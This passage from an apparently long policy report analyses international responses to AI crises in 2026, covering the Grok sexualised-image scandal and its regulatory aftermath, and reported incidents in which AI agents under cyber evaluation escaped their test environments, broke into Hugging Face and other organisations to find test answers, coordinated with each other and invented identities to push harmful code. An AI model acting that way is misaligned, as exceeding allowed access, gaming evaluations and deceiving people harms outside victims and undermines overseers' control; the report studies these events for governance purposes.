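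Some of this disagreement is about what counts as governance. Leicht means binding limits agreed in advance, while Klein and Patrick include scientific reports, technical standards and help for poorer countries. The events of 2026 support both views to some extent. The United States rejected the UN panel, as Leicht would have expected, but it kept working with nine partners on testing methods, where an agreement required it to give up almost nothing. Leicht was less accurate about China. He expected countries that wanted American chips and models to be wary of any process led by Beijing, but Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia and Vietnam all joined WAICO.

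WAICO is also a problem for the other side. Klein and Patrick warned in 2024 that dissatisfied governments might shop around for a friendlier forum or set up rivals to existing bodies, citing cyberspace as an example. They hoped that shared principles would limit the damage. Roberts and colleagues wanted governments to give existing institutions more capacity. Both papers predate the American withdrawals, which make those remedies harder to carry out.

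Leicht expects narrow deals after a crisis and wants experts to prepare short, practical texts that leaders could adopt at an emergency summit. His best example is the 2015 agreement that limited Iran's nuclear programme, which the United States, China and Russia all supported. That deal relied on the IAEA, which already had trained inspectors and decades of experience checking nuclear sites. A similar deal on AI would need inspectors accepted by both the United States and China, and none existed in July 2026.

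## The Grok image scandal of January 2026

In the first big AI scandal of 2026, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI offers on his social network X, produced sexualised pictures of real people, including children, when users asked for them. The failure was obvious without an inspection, and governments with very different politics agreed that it was wrong. Yet two countries blocked Grok while others opened separate investigations under separate laws, and in early December the European Commission had still not decided its case. These differences probably had less to do with disagreement about values than with the reach of each country's law, the lack of any body with authority over AI across borders, and the politics of regulating an American company.

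### What Grok produced

Users could tell Grok to undress the person in a photograph, either by uploading the photograph or by tagging Grok's account on X. By late December 2025, Grok was generating thousands of these images an hour, according to Just Security's *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like*.

The main estimates come from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, which put the number of sexualised images at about 3 million (The Star, *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market*, 2026). Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, cites the group's count of at least 23,000 images of children and describes them all as child sexual abuse material. Regulators have said only that some images "may amount to" such material. Musk said he knew of "literally zero" naked underage images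 made by Grok, but his denial covers only nudity, and many of the pictures showed people in bikinis or underwear.

xAI had put little effort into preventing this. Internal documents reportedly show that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, Vergnolle writes, while the chatbot had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of the year.

Condemnation was broad even in the United States. The Senate unanimously passed the Defiance Act, which would let victims sue over such images, and 35 state attorneys general wrote to xAI to demand that it act, according to Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit*. Just Security calls the scandal an easy case because no country protects child sexual abuse material as free expression. But by the centre's figures, images of children made up less than 1% of the total. Most of the rest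 showed adults, and not every country that agrees it is wrong to undress a stranger with AI has a law against it.

### The first two weeks

Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, contacted X on 5 January and gave it until 9 January to explain itself (RTTNews, *UK's Ofcom Launches Probe Into X Over Online Safety Concerns*). X met the deadline, and Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January. By then, Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok (Ars Technica, *UK probes X over Grok CSAM scandal; Elon Musk cries censorship*), and the European Commission had ordered X to keep its internal documents about Grok until the end of 2026 (Tsimitakis, 2026, *EU Orders X to Preserve Data Amid Sexualised Deepfakes Furore*).

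Other authorities used whatever powers they had. India demanded compliance reports, and Brazil's chief prosecutor gave X five days to stop the images or face legal action. American senators asked Apple and Google to remove X from their app stores. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, demanded that xAI immediately stop creating and distributing the images, according to Law360's *Gibson Dunn Sullivan Cromwell Lead SpaceX XAI Merger* (2026).

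The company gave way in stages, first limiting image generation to paying subscribers (PC Gamer, *EU investigating Grok and X over whether it made citizens 'collateral damage'*). By 15 January it had announced a technical block that stopped all users, including paying ones, from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing (Armangau, *X bans sexually explicit Grok deepfakes*, 2026). X also said that Grok would stop "undressing" people in jurisdictions where this is illegal (IT Brief UK, *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk*, 2026). The changes left at least one large gap, since Politico found that they did not apply to people using Grok's built-in assistant (BABL AI, *EU Weighs Ban on 'Nudification' Apps After Grok Deepfake Scandal*, 2026).

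A software company can limit a safeguard to certain countries much more easily than an aircraft manufacturer can. Boeing did not build a European version of the 737 MAX, so the improved sensor system that EASA demanded will eventually reach airlines everywhere. X can check where a user is and apply a different rule in each country at almost no cost. A strict regulator therefore protects its own residents but may not protect anyone else.

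### What the regulators could compel

| Authority | Formal action | Strongest sanction | What it could not reach | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom | Investigation of X, 12 January | Fine of up to 10% of worldwide revenue; court-ordered blocking | xAI itself | Narrowed in October, with no provisional notice by then |
| European Commission | Investigation of X, 26 January | Fine of up to 6% of worldwide turnover | Stand-alone image apps, until December | No outcome |
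| California | Demand to xAI in January, and an investigation | Lawsuit under state law | Conduct outside state law | Apparently no lawsuit by late November |
| Virginia and Oregon | Lawsuits against SpaceX, 23 November | Court orders and penalties | Users in other states | Just begun |

Ofcom is investigating X but not xAI, because the Online Safety Act does not extend that far, according to MLex's *UK online safety probe into X's Grok constrained by law, excludes xAI*. On 3 February, Britain's data protection regulator opened a separate investigation into whether xAI had mishandled people's personal data (Bloomberg Law's *Elon Musk's xAI Faces Second UK Probe for Grok Sexualized Images* (2026)), so even within one country, two regulators had to divide the incident between them.

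In October Ofcom dropped part of its case, at least for now. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) explains that some accounts without age checks could reach pornography on X. This problem had little to do with Grok, and X fixed it when Ofcom complained. Ofcom is now focusing on whether X protected people from illegal content. If it finds reasonable grounds to think X broke the law, it must issue a provisional notice and consider X's reply before making a final decision.

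Blocking X in Britain would require a court order, and Ofcom finds that process slow. In *Online Safety Act*, a letter to a House of Lords committee, Ofcom's head of online safety explains that the regulator can seek an order only while a service is still breaking the rules (Griffiths, 2026). A company can therefore escape the threat of blocking by withdrawing a feature once regulators notice it. Even a temporary order requires about as much evidence as a permanent one. Griffiths suggests that Parliament consider letting Ofcom order urgent interim measures itself.

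He also wrote in his letter that Ofcom had imposed 31 fines on 11 companies under the Act, worth over £7 million, and that only two of the companies had paid, a total of £135,000. Most of the companies were small and based abroad. X is more likely to have British assets that a court could seize, so a fine against it would probably be easier to collect.

The European Commission opened a formal investigation under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, two weeks after Ofcom opened its own. It is examining whether X assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok, and whether X sent the Commission a risk report before adding it, according to the Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). Much of the evidence should be in X's own documents. Vergnolle read the three annual risk reports that X had published and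 found that none mentioned Grok as a risk and that one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item".

She treats the case as a test of whether the EU can enforce the law at all, but eleven months without a decision is not unusual for the Commission. It opened an investigation of Meta in April 2024 and announced preliminary findings on scam advertisements only on 3 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026). At the same pace, X would receive preliminary findings about Grok in September 2028. The Grok case is narrower and should go faster, but the process is too slow to serve as an emergency procedure.

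In the United States, the response has mostly moved to the courts. Musk merged xAI into his rocket company, SpaceX, in February, so lawsuits over Grok now involve a much larger business. Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX on 23 November. *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes these as the first state lawsuits against the company. Both suits rely on consumer protection law. Virginia argues that the company falsely assured users that their data and images would be safe on X (Virginia Attorney General's Office, *Attorneys General Jones and Rayfield File Suit Against SpaceX*). Four people have also brought a proposed class action in San José. KQED reports that the company has asked the judge to move that case to Texas and pause it during related criminal proceedings.

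France has gone further than most by treating the matter as a possible crime. Police raided X's offices in Paris, and in April Musk ignored a summons to answer prosecutors' questions about several allegations, including complicity in distributing child sexual abuse material. French prosecutors can pursue the company's staff and assets in France, but they have little power over Musk while he stays in the United States.

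### New laws in Britain and the EU

In mid-January, Britain brought forward a law that made creating such deepfakes a crime, according to IAPP's *MEPs press European Commission for clarity on legality of deepfake apps*. That month, 57 members of the European Parliament called on the EU to ban "nudification" tools, which generate naked images of real people. EU negotiators agreed on a ban in May (Law Society of Ireland, *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps*, 2026), and it took effect on 2 December.

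This was quick for a law covering 27 countries, mainly because the EU was already amending the AI Act. Legislators added the ban to a package that the Commission had proposed to simplify the Act, much as they had added rules for generative AI to the original bill after ChatGPT appeared. The ban covers systems designed to make such images and also general systems without reasonable safeguards. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples.

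One day later, nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still available in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026). That is too soon to judge the law, and the Commission had begun asking Apple, Google and Meta how they keep such apps off their platforms (Euronews' *EU ban on sexualised AI deepfakes takes effect* (2026)). Vergnolle doubts that the EU needed another rule when it had not enforced its existing ones. She is probably right about Grok, since the Digital Services Act already covered AI tools inside large platforms. But that law does not cover separate nudification apps (Tech Policy Press' *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification But Key Challenges Remain*), so the ban closes a gap.

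### Missing channels or missing will

Just Security argues that the patchwork came from "a clear failure of infrastructure rather than political will". Major governments reacted within days but had no diplomatic channel for acting together on AI. It proposes a rapid response network of AI safety institutes, including China's. When an AI harm crosses borders, the institutes would have to share data within 24 to 48 hours. Governments would also sign agreements requiring each regulator to respond to another's warning as far as its own law allows.

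Faster warnings would have made little difference in January, because the images were on a public social network and regulators everywhere had heard about them. The duty to respond would not have added much either, because Ofcom would still have needed a court order to block X and the Commission would still have had to follow its procedure. The proposal includes a minimum response that every signatory could manage, but such a response is unlikely to be very strong. The institutes are also an awkward choice, since several have shifted their focus towards security and away from harms like this one.

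The EU offers a partial test of the argument. Unlike most of the world, it has a single authority, the Commission, that can investigate a platform on behalf of 27 countries and fine it heavily. The Commission's investigation under the Digital Services Act spared the EU a patchwork of 27 separate ones, but it has not been faster than Ofcom's. A joint body would probably have made the response more uniform but no quicker.

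Governments condemned the images, but they disagreed about who may punish an American company for them. The Trump administration has pressed Europe to scale back enforcement of the Digital Services Act. It is also joining Musk's attempt to overturn a separate €120 million fine that the Commission imposed on X for breaking transparency rules, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*. A rapid response network that included the United States would have depended on a government that opposed its partners' main means of enforcement.

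Better channels between the authorities would have helped most with the investigations. The European Commission, French prosecutors, Ofcom and the British data regulator all need to know how Grok worked, who approved the feature and what the company knew. If the law let them pool their evidence, as aviation regulators did in the joint review of the 737 MAX, they could save months and compare what the company told each of them. They could also have jointly demanded in January a block that applied everywhere.

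The limits the regulators ran into were in the laws themselves and had little to do with institutional decay. Ofcom's powers over illegal content date only from March 2025, and the Digital Services Act is also recent. The regulators were using these powers on a problem like this for the first time.

### Whether national pressure was enough

Separate national responses arguably worked better than a joint one would have. X announced its block for all users ten days after Ofcom first contacted it. Governments took five months to agree on the Chernobyl conventions, which was unusually fast. An international body on AI would have had to hear X's side and probably overcome American objections. Indonesia and Malaysia could act immediately because they needed nobody's permission. Because several regulators were threatening different penalties, X also could not end the pressure by satisfying or outlasting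 just one of them.

The company evidently took the threat seriously. SpaceX warned in April that the investigations could hurt its access to markets. MLex reports that in August the company said it had set aside more than $350 million for probable litigation costs, though this also covers disputes over privacy and intellectual property. Nobody outside the company can tell how much of the change in January was due to regulators, and how much to bad publicity, private lawsuits or fear of losing its place in the app stores.

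The speed of the response is also less impressive given the harm. Grok had been making thousands of images an hour since December, so it could make a great many more in ten days, and the early changes left gaps. National pressure worked as well as it did because the harm was easy to see and one company could switch the feature off. It also left people unequally protected. Where the law does not forbid such images, X has promised less and could withdraw its promises. The people in the photographs may also live in a different country from the user who asks Grok to undress them.

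## AI models that attacked outside systems in 2026, and the response

In the summer of 2026, two American developers and a British government institute reported that AI models they were testing had broken into outsiders' computers, or tried to, although nobody had told them to attack those targets. Grok, by contrast, had produced its images at users' request, and anyone on X could see them. The attacks are the closest real test so far of whether an AI crisis produces joint rules, though they did far less damage than the payments outage imagined earlier. By the end of November, governments and companies had made several new commitments on AI safety. The international ones were not legally binding, and only one included both the United States and China.

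### What the developers and the British institute reported

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced on 16 July that an AI agent had broken into its systems. The company apparently did not know whose agent it was. OpenAI connected the break-in to its own tests on 20 July and disclosed this publicly the next day. OpenAI (2026) explained that it had been measuring how well several models could carry out cyberattacks, with some of their safeguards switched off. The models were not supposed to have internet access, but they got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for answers to the test.

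OpenAI gave a longer account on 26 August in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The agents had taken control of some of Hugging Face's servers and obtained "limited private data". Agents that should have worked separately shared discoveries and divided up the work, although some refused to take part. A team at OpenAI had noticed forbidden internet access in late May, about six weeks before the break-in, but the managers who dealt with a related outage in early July did not know how serious the problem was. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the models got into Hugging Face. That estimate may be optimistic, because the company improved its monitors after studying the incident.

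OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations, beginning in April. In the worst case, they reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. Anthropic had managed to contact two of the organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

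ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026) calls the incident an escape in its headline, but Anthropic describes it as closer to an operational failure. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing company had left the connection open. The distinction affects what a rule should require, because secure test facilities would not be enough if the models themselves were the main problem. Anthropic has an interest in the milder description, and its evidence is mixed. Its newest model stopped after concluding that its target was real, but an older one continued after recognising that its target was real.

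According to the *Incident Report* from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), the institute ran a cyber test 122 times in late July, using seven models. In ten of the runs, agents acted against real people or organisations without the testers' approval. One agent invented several identities to persuade a volunteer to accept harmful code into a public software project, but the volunteer refused. AISI found no resulting harm. It had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters, and it had not told the agents what they must not do online.

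Of the 19 unapproved actions, Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in a single run. That implies misconduct in nine of 43 Mythos runs (21%) and one of 35 GPT-5.6 Sol runs (3%). Some agents reused accounts and material that an earlier agent had left behind, so the runs were not independent and these figures are a poor basis for ranking the companies.

More cases came to light in September. ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents had used several US government websites in unexpected ways, though the company found no sign of a breach. Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI systems, traced a failed attack on an Education Department website to agents that appeared to be OpenAI's. The lab also found failed attempts to hack Library and Archives Canada in May and June. It told the Canadian government on 28 September,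 four months after the first attempt. A headline in Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI agents had leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users. OpenAI had written in August that the Hugging Face events did not affect its customers' data. The leak may have happened in other tests, but outsiders had to rely on the company to find and disclose it.

The developers probably did not stage the incidents to show off their products, because Hugging Face announced the break-in before OpenAI did and a government institute saw similar behaviour in its own tests. Some commentators had wondered whether they were staged, according to Pinsent Masons. The known harm was small, with no reported injuries or long loss of essential services. The incidents were mainly evidence of what a more capable model might do, and OpenAI called the Hugging Face break-in a "warning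 shot".

Attribution took four days in the Hugging Face case, compared with more than seven months for WannaCry and NotPetya. It was quick because OpenAI had the records and chose to admit responsibility. There was no such admission in the Canadian case. Transluce saw similarities to earlier OpenAI activity but would not confidently attribute the attempts to the company, which was still reviewing the findings in October.

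### The commitments that followed

| Date in 2026 | Step | Who joined | Who stayed out | Legally binding? | Did the incidents cause it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25–26 September | AI dialogue and incident channel | United States and China | All other countries | No | Not the dialogue; possibly the channel |
| 29 September | White House agreement | President Trump and six American companies | Other governments and foreign developers | No | Largely |
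| 15 October and mid-November | Assessors inside developers | Anthropic, OpenAI and their chosen assessors | Other developers had no duty to follow | No public duty | Probably |
| 16 October | Leak of Anthropic's draft bill | Anthropic | Congress had not adopted it | Only if passed | Unclear |
| 9 November | Paris Call | Six countries and ten companies | United States, China, Google and Meta | No | Probably in part |
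| 23 November | Barbados summit | Barbados, the UN secretary-general and other participants | No commitment from the US or China | No | Probably in part |

The companies acted before any of this. OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models, and its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold in late August. In late September it also delayed a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its researchers had safety concerns. These measures slowed OpenAI's work and cost it money, a greater sacrifice than most of the later declarations required of anyone. But competitors could keep training, and OpenAI could decide for itself when to resume.

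### The White House and Congress

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Each company promised to set up internal controls, hire an independent auditor to check that they work, and have a board committee review the results (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). According to the commitment, it "may make sense" to turn these steps into law over time.

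The incidents clearly influenced the agreement, since its controls are supposed to stop models from hacking into other systems. Trump also wanted to calm public fears about AI and reduce local opposition to data centres, and the executives agreed to do more for the communities around those centres. Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already taking some of the promised steps or had previously committed to them.

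Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but it has no enforcement mechanism (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). He also told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, 2026). American nuclear operators police each other through INPO's inspections, but the AI companies have so far agreed only to hire auditors and send the results to their own boards. Trump plans to appoint a board of about ten people (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). That board could take on a role like INPO's if it gets staff and access to the audits.

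Trump defended self-policing partly on practical grounds, saying, "It's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models." Inspection is difficult, but Britain's institute tests American models, and the United States has a government centre that works on AI standards. Trump's political preferences probably mattered more than the difficulty of inspection. Earlier the same day he had promised never to "stifle" the technology, and he continued to oppose federal legislation.

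Congress had no agreed proposal ready. According to Duball, House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that advances in technology and a lack of consensus had "rendered obsolete" the ideas in an earlier House report on AI. In Kingdon's terms, a policy window had opened, but the available proposal was out of date. A June executive order on advanced AI came before OpenAI's disclosure, so it was not a response to these incidents.

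Anthropic had been circulating its own bill, which Politico published on 16 October. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that safety advocates thought it was weaker than the main bill before Congress. To block a model, the government would have had to show a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and the companies' outside evaluators would not have needed a licence. The bill would also have overridden some state laws, though Anthropic conceded that this part was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

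The July incidents would probably not have met a requirement to prove imminent catastrophe, because they caused little harm and became known only afterwards. But the bill would have given the federal government a legal power that the White House agreement does not. The leak also shows how much governments depend on developers both to write the rules and to follow them.

The incidents led to one process that could bind a company, a class action in California. The plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of breaking the state's computer fraud law and argue that the company cannot defend itself by saying the models acted autonomously. A court could order damages without waiting for Congress, but it would rule only on OpenAI's conduct under California law. A victim in Brazil or Indonesia might have to bring a separate case under different rules.

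### Assessors inside the companies

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had given six staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to its employees'. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic compares them to the examiners that bank regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), these organisations publish independently within an agreed scope, but the company can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

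This gives a few outsiders much better access than they had in July. Assessors working inside the company might have learned in May that OpenAI's agents were reaching the internet. But comparing them to bank examiners overstates their power, because an examiner works for a regulator that can punish the bank. METR can publish criticism, but it cannot order a developer to stop a training run. Unlike the Boeing employees who checked their own company's designs for a public authority, these assessors are independent, but no authority has to act on what they find.

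METR has also become something like a common investigator. With Redwood Research, another AI safety group, it published an independent report on the Hugging Face incident. Anthropic was discussing a review of its three incidents with METR, and AISI intended to commission one too. If both remaining reviews go ahead, one organisation will have examined incidents at two rival companies and a foreign government's institute, which would make the findings much easier to compare. No treaty or law gave METR this role. The role depends on continued invitations, and other governments have not agreed to accept METR's conclusions.

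AISI's incident complicates the hope that governments will do this work instead. The institute is one of the few public bodies able to test the strongest models, yet it had no monitoring designed to catch agents misbehaving during the test. It noticed the problem through its general security systems and then stopped the runs within an hour. Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, warned that detecting incidents afterwards "will not be enough" (Muncaster, 2026, *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*). More testing by more governments would therefore add some risk unless their security improved too.

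### The United States and China

During Trump's visit to Beijing in May, he and Xi Jinping agreed to hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Asia Times notes that Reuters reported the plan on 21 July, the day OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face break-in. Since the agreement dates from May, the incidents did not cause the dialogue, although they gave the two governments more to discuss.

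At their Washington summit in late September, the two leaders added a communication channel for AI incidents, which the May announcement had not mentioned. The attacks on outside systems may have prompted this, since they were the main new development on the subject between May and September. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes both countries' published texts, which are almost identical except that the American one refers to "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. Neither passage defines an incident or requires either country to report one, whereas the Chernobyl notification convention created a duty to warn.

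A channel could still help. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese bank, officials in Beijing could quickly ask whether the attack was deliberate. The answer would help only if they believed it, and so far there is no agreed way to check. Wu (2026) reports in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* that some experts thought the summit's working groups could keep problems from escalating, although the summit produced no major breakthroughs.

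Xi said that AI must develop under human control, while Trump had repeatedly dismissed fears that it threatens humanity, according to ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). On 28 September, China called its AI dialogue with the US an "important pathway", according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). The next day, Trump said he had not wanted to do anything with China on AI "because we're leading".

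The dialogue seems to have gone ahead anyway. On 11 November, the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had announced its launch. His involvement is consistent with an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, which found that the two countries' trade negotiators were handling most contacts on AI. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that the two sides had also discussed AI during trade consultations just before the summit. Trade negotiators meet often, so they can keep talking when relations are poor, but they may also be tempted to bargain over safety along with tariffs and chips.

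China was also tightening its rules. Its economic planning agency announced on 3 November that it would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards from development to use, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). The same month, an essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models were showing signs of escaping human constraints. LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The warning matches what American companies had disclosed that summer, but any connection between the two is a guess. Neither the agency's plans nor the essay would give foreign experts access to a Chinese model.

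### Paris and Barbados

France and Canada were among six countries that signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November, together with ten companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the text sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk.

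The promise to share alerts addresses a problem exposed by the summer's incidents, in which two of Anthropic's victims did not know that anyone had broken in. But the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Google and Meta had agreed at the White House six weeks earlier to accept external auditors, so they did not oppose all outside scrutiny. They may have preferred an arrangement with their own government, or seen no advantage in answering to several others. OpenAI and Anthropic signed both texts and could carry practices from one group of signatories to the other.

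Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres closed a Special Summit on AI Safety in Barbados by asking governments to agree on a global framework within a year. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he wanted independent ways to evaluate powerful models and more openness about serious incidents and near misses. Including near misses would be an advance, because most of the 2026 cases caused no known harm and governments might otherwise exclude them.

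Participants in Barbados also had other priorities. Prime Minister Mia Mottley said every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms, and participants proposed regional pools of computer chips. The summit's final document, the Bridgetown Call to Action, urged governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in poorer countries. Such investment would help more countries examine models themselves, but the document is not binding. It is hard to say how much of it the incidents caused, because poorer countries had been asking for similar help before July.

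Guterres's successor will be in office for nearly all of the year before the deadline. The Chernobyl conventions show that such a timetable is possible, but experts had finished both texts within four months of the accident. By early December 2026, more than four months after OpenAI's disclosure, governments had apparently not begun drafting a comparable agreement on AI.

### Consolidation or parallel declarations

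None of the four outcomes fully describes the result. Governments have not created a central body or a shared set of binding rules. China is strengthening control at home, but the United States has mostly left its companies to supervise themselves, so central control within states describes only one of the two. Some bodies have begun to act together by sharing information, as METR and the developers have done and financial regulators are doing on AI-driven cyberattacks. There has been no lasting legal change so far, but it is too early to rule it out.

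The case that consolidation has begun rests on how similar the commitments are. The Paris Call, the US-China channel and Guterres's appeal all cover sharing information about incidents. The White House agreement, the Paris Call and Guterres's appeal all include outside evaluation, which Anthropic and OpenAI have started to put into practice. Within about two months, governments that would never have signed one document together have accepted or heard much the same proposals. If another incident occurs, negotiators will have wording to copy and some experience of whether the arrangements work. Governments used the IAEA's 1985 guidelines in a similar way, turning them into a treaty the next year.

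On the other reading, these are parallel declarations that don't change who has authority. In December, as before July, developers decided who could examine their models and what to tell the public, though OpenAI and Anthropic had chosen to reveal more. The United States and China can ignore the Paris Call because they never joined it, and no rule requires them to use their own channel. None of the commitments requires a powerful government or company to accept a decision it dislikes.

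This second reading fits the evidence better for now. The wording is similar, but the IAEA's guidelines became a treaty only after Chernobyl, and the 2026 incidents have neither caused comparable harm abroad nor led a reluctant power to change its position. They are also weak evidence about the effects of institutional decay, because governments still met in Paris and Barbados despite cuts at older bodies. A better test will come when an assessor inside one of the companies reports that a valuable model is unsafe and the company wants to release it anyway.

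## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table below compares thirteen shocks. One is the Second World War, included because of the monetary institutions that followed it. "Capacity" means what the relevant institutions could do just before the shock.

| Shock | Prior capacity | Cause agreed? | Harm across borders? | Main powers' interests aligned? | Proposal ready? | Outcome |
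|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking crisis, 1931 | Weak | No | Yes | No | No | Rival currency and trade blocs |
| Second World War | Weak | Mostly | Yes | Partly | Yes | IMF and World Bank |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Strong | Yes | No | No | Partly | Voluntary guidelines and reviews |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Strong | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Two treaties in five months |
| SARS, 2003 | Partial | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Binding regulations in two years |
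| Banking crisis, 2008 | Strong | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Joint rescue, then joint bank rules |
| Fukushima, 2011 | Strong | Yes | Little | No | Yes | Voluntary plan and declaration |
| WannaCry and NotPetya, 2017 | Partial | Late and disputed | Yes | No | Partly | New national agencies, split UN talks |
| 737 MAX, 2018–19 | Partial | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Separate decisions, mostly the same fixes |
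| COVID-19, 2020 | Partial | Disputed | Yes | No | Partly | Split responses, then a treaty not yet in force |
| Grok images, 2026 | Weak | Yes | Yes | No | No | Separate national cases |
| AI attacks on outside systems, 2026 | Weak | Mostly | Little | No | No | Non-binding commitments |
| PHP flaws, 2026 | Partial | Yes | Yes | Yes, on warnings | Yes | Joint warnings, no rules on releasing models |

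The outcomes correspond most closely to whether the main powers' interests aligned. In all six cases where they aligned at least partly, governments or regulators mostly acted together. The other seven cases led to separate action, voluntary measures or, after COVID-19, a treaty that still lacks its annex.

Institutional capacity before the shock matches the outcomes much less closely. Governments adopted lasting joint rules after four of the shocks: the Second World War, Chernobyl, SARS and the 2008 financial crisis. Capacity was weak before one of these, partial before another and strong before the other two. It was also strong before Three Mile Island and Fukushima, but governments agreed only on voluntary measures after those accidents.

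### Doubtful codings

The column on interests may match the outcomes too well, because once governments have signed an agreement, it is easy to conclude that their interests aligned. The coding should therefore rest on evidence from before the outcome. For Chernobyl, that evidence is the G7 statement of May 1986 and Gorbachev's letter to the IAEA, and for 2008 it is the swap lines that the Federal Reserve opened nine months before Lehman Brothers failed. There is less evidence for SARS. China obstructed WHO's investigators early in 2003 but accepted the new regulations two years later, so coding its interests as "partly" aligned is a compromise.

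Governments' interests also align on particular proposals rather than on a crisis as a whole. After the PHP flaws became public, every government wanted owners to install the patch. If the proposal had concerned who may release an AI model that finds such flaws, the entry for aligned interests would be "no". Likewise, in 1986 the United States supported a duty to report nuclear accidents, but in 2015 it opposed a duty to upgrade old reactors.

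Some of the entries for capacity are debatable too. The BIS was weak in 1931 partly because it was new and had little money. But according to the IMF's *Governance, Assistance, and Interference* (2022), its creation had also led to disputes over whether governments or supposedly apolitical financial bodies should control monetary policy. The "partial" entry for the 737 MAX averages a weakened FAA with several capable foreign regulators, which hides that the foreign regulators made up for the FAA's weakness.

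Whether a case counts as having agreement about the cause depends on what people needed to know. After Chernobyl, knowing where the fallout came from was enough for a treaty on warnings. For COVID-19, scientists identified the virus quickly, but governments disputed its origin. Coding COVID-19 as a "yes" would be defensible, and would make agreement about the cause look less important.

### Chatham House's four factors

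Wilkinson and colleagues at Chatham House name four factors that affect whether a crisis leads to effective governance:

- Framing: whether people see an isolated failure or a shared threat that calls for an exceptional response.
- Legitimate authority: whether someone can make quick decisions that others accept. If others contest that authority, the response fragments or stalls.
- Existing pathways: laws, forums and emergency procedures through which decisions become action.
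- Aligned incentives: whether enough of the important actors want the reform to last after the alarm has passed.

These factors fit 2008 and COVID-19 well, but those are two of the three crises that Wilkinson and colleagues studied in detail. Their fit with the nuclear accidents is more impressive. After each accident, the IAEA offered a pathway, but governments adopted treaties only when their incentives aligned.

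The 737 MAX is harder to explain. Most of the regulators ended up requiring much the same fixes, even though foreign regulators had openly contested the FAA's authority by grounding the aircraft before it did. Under the theory, this should have fragmented or stalled the response. It probably did less damage than expected because the regulators had the same crash data and each could act without the FAA.

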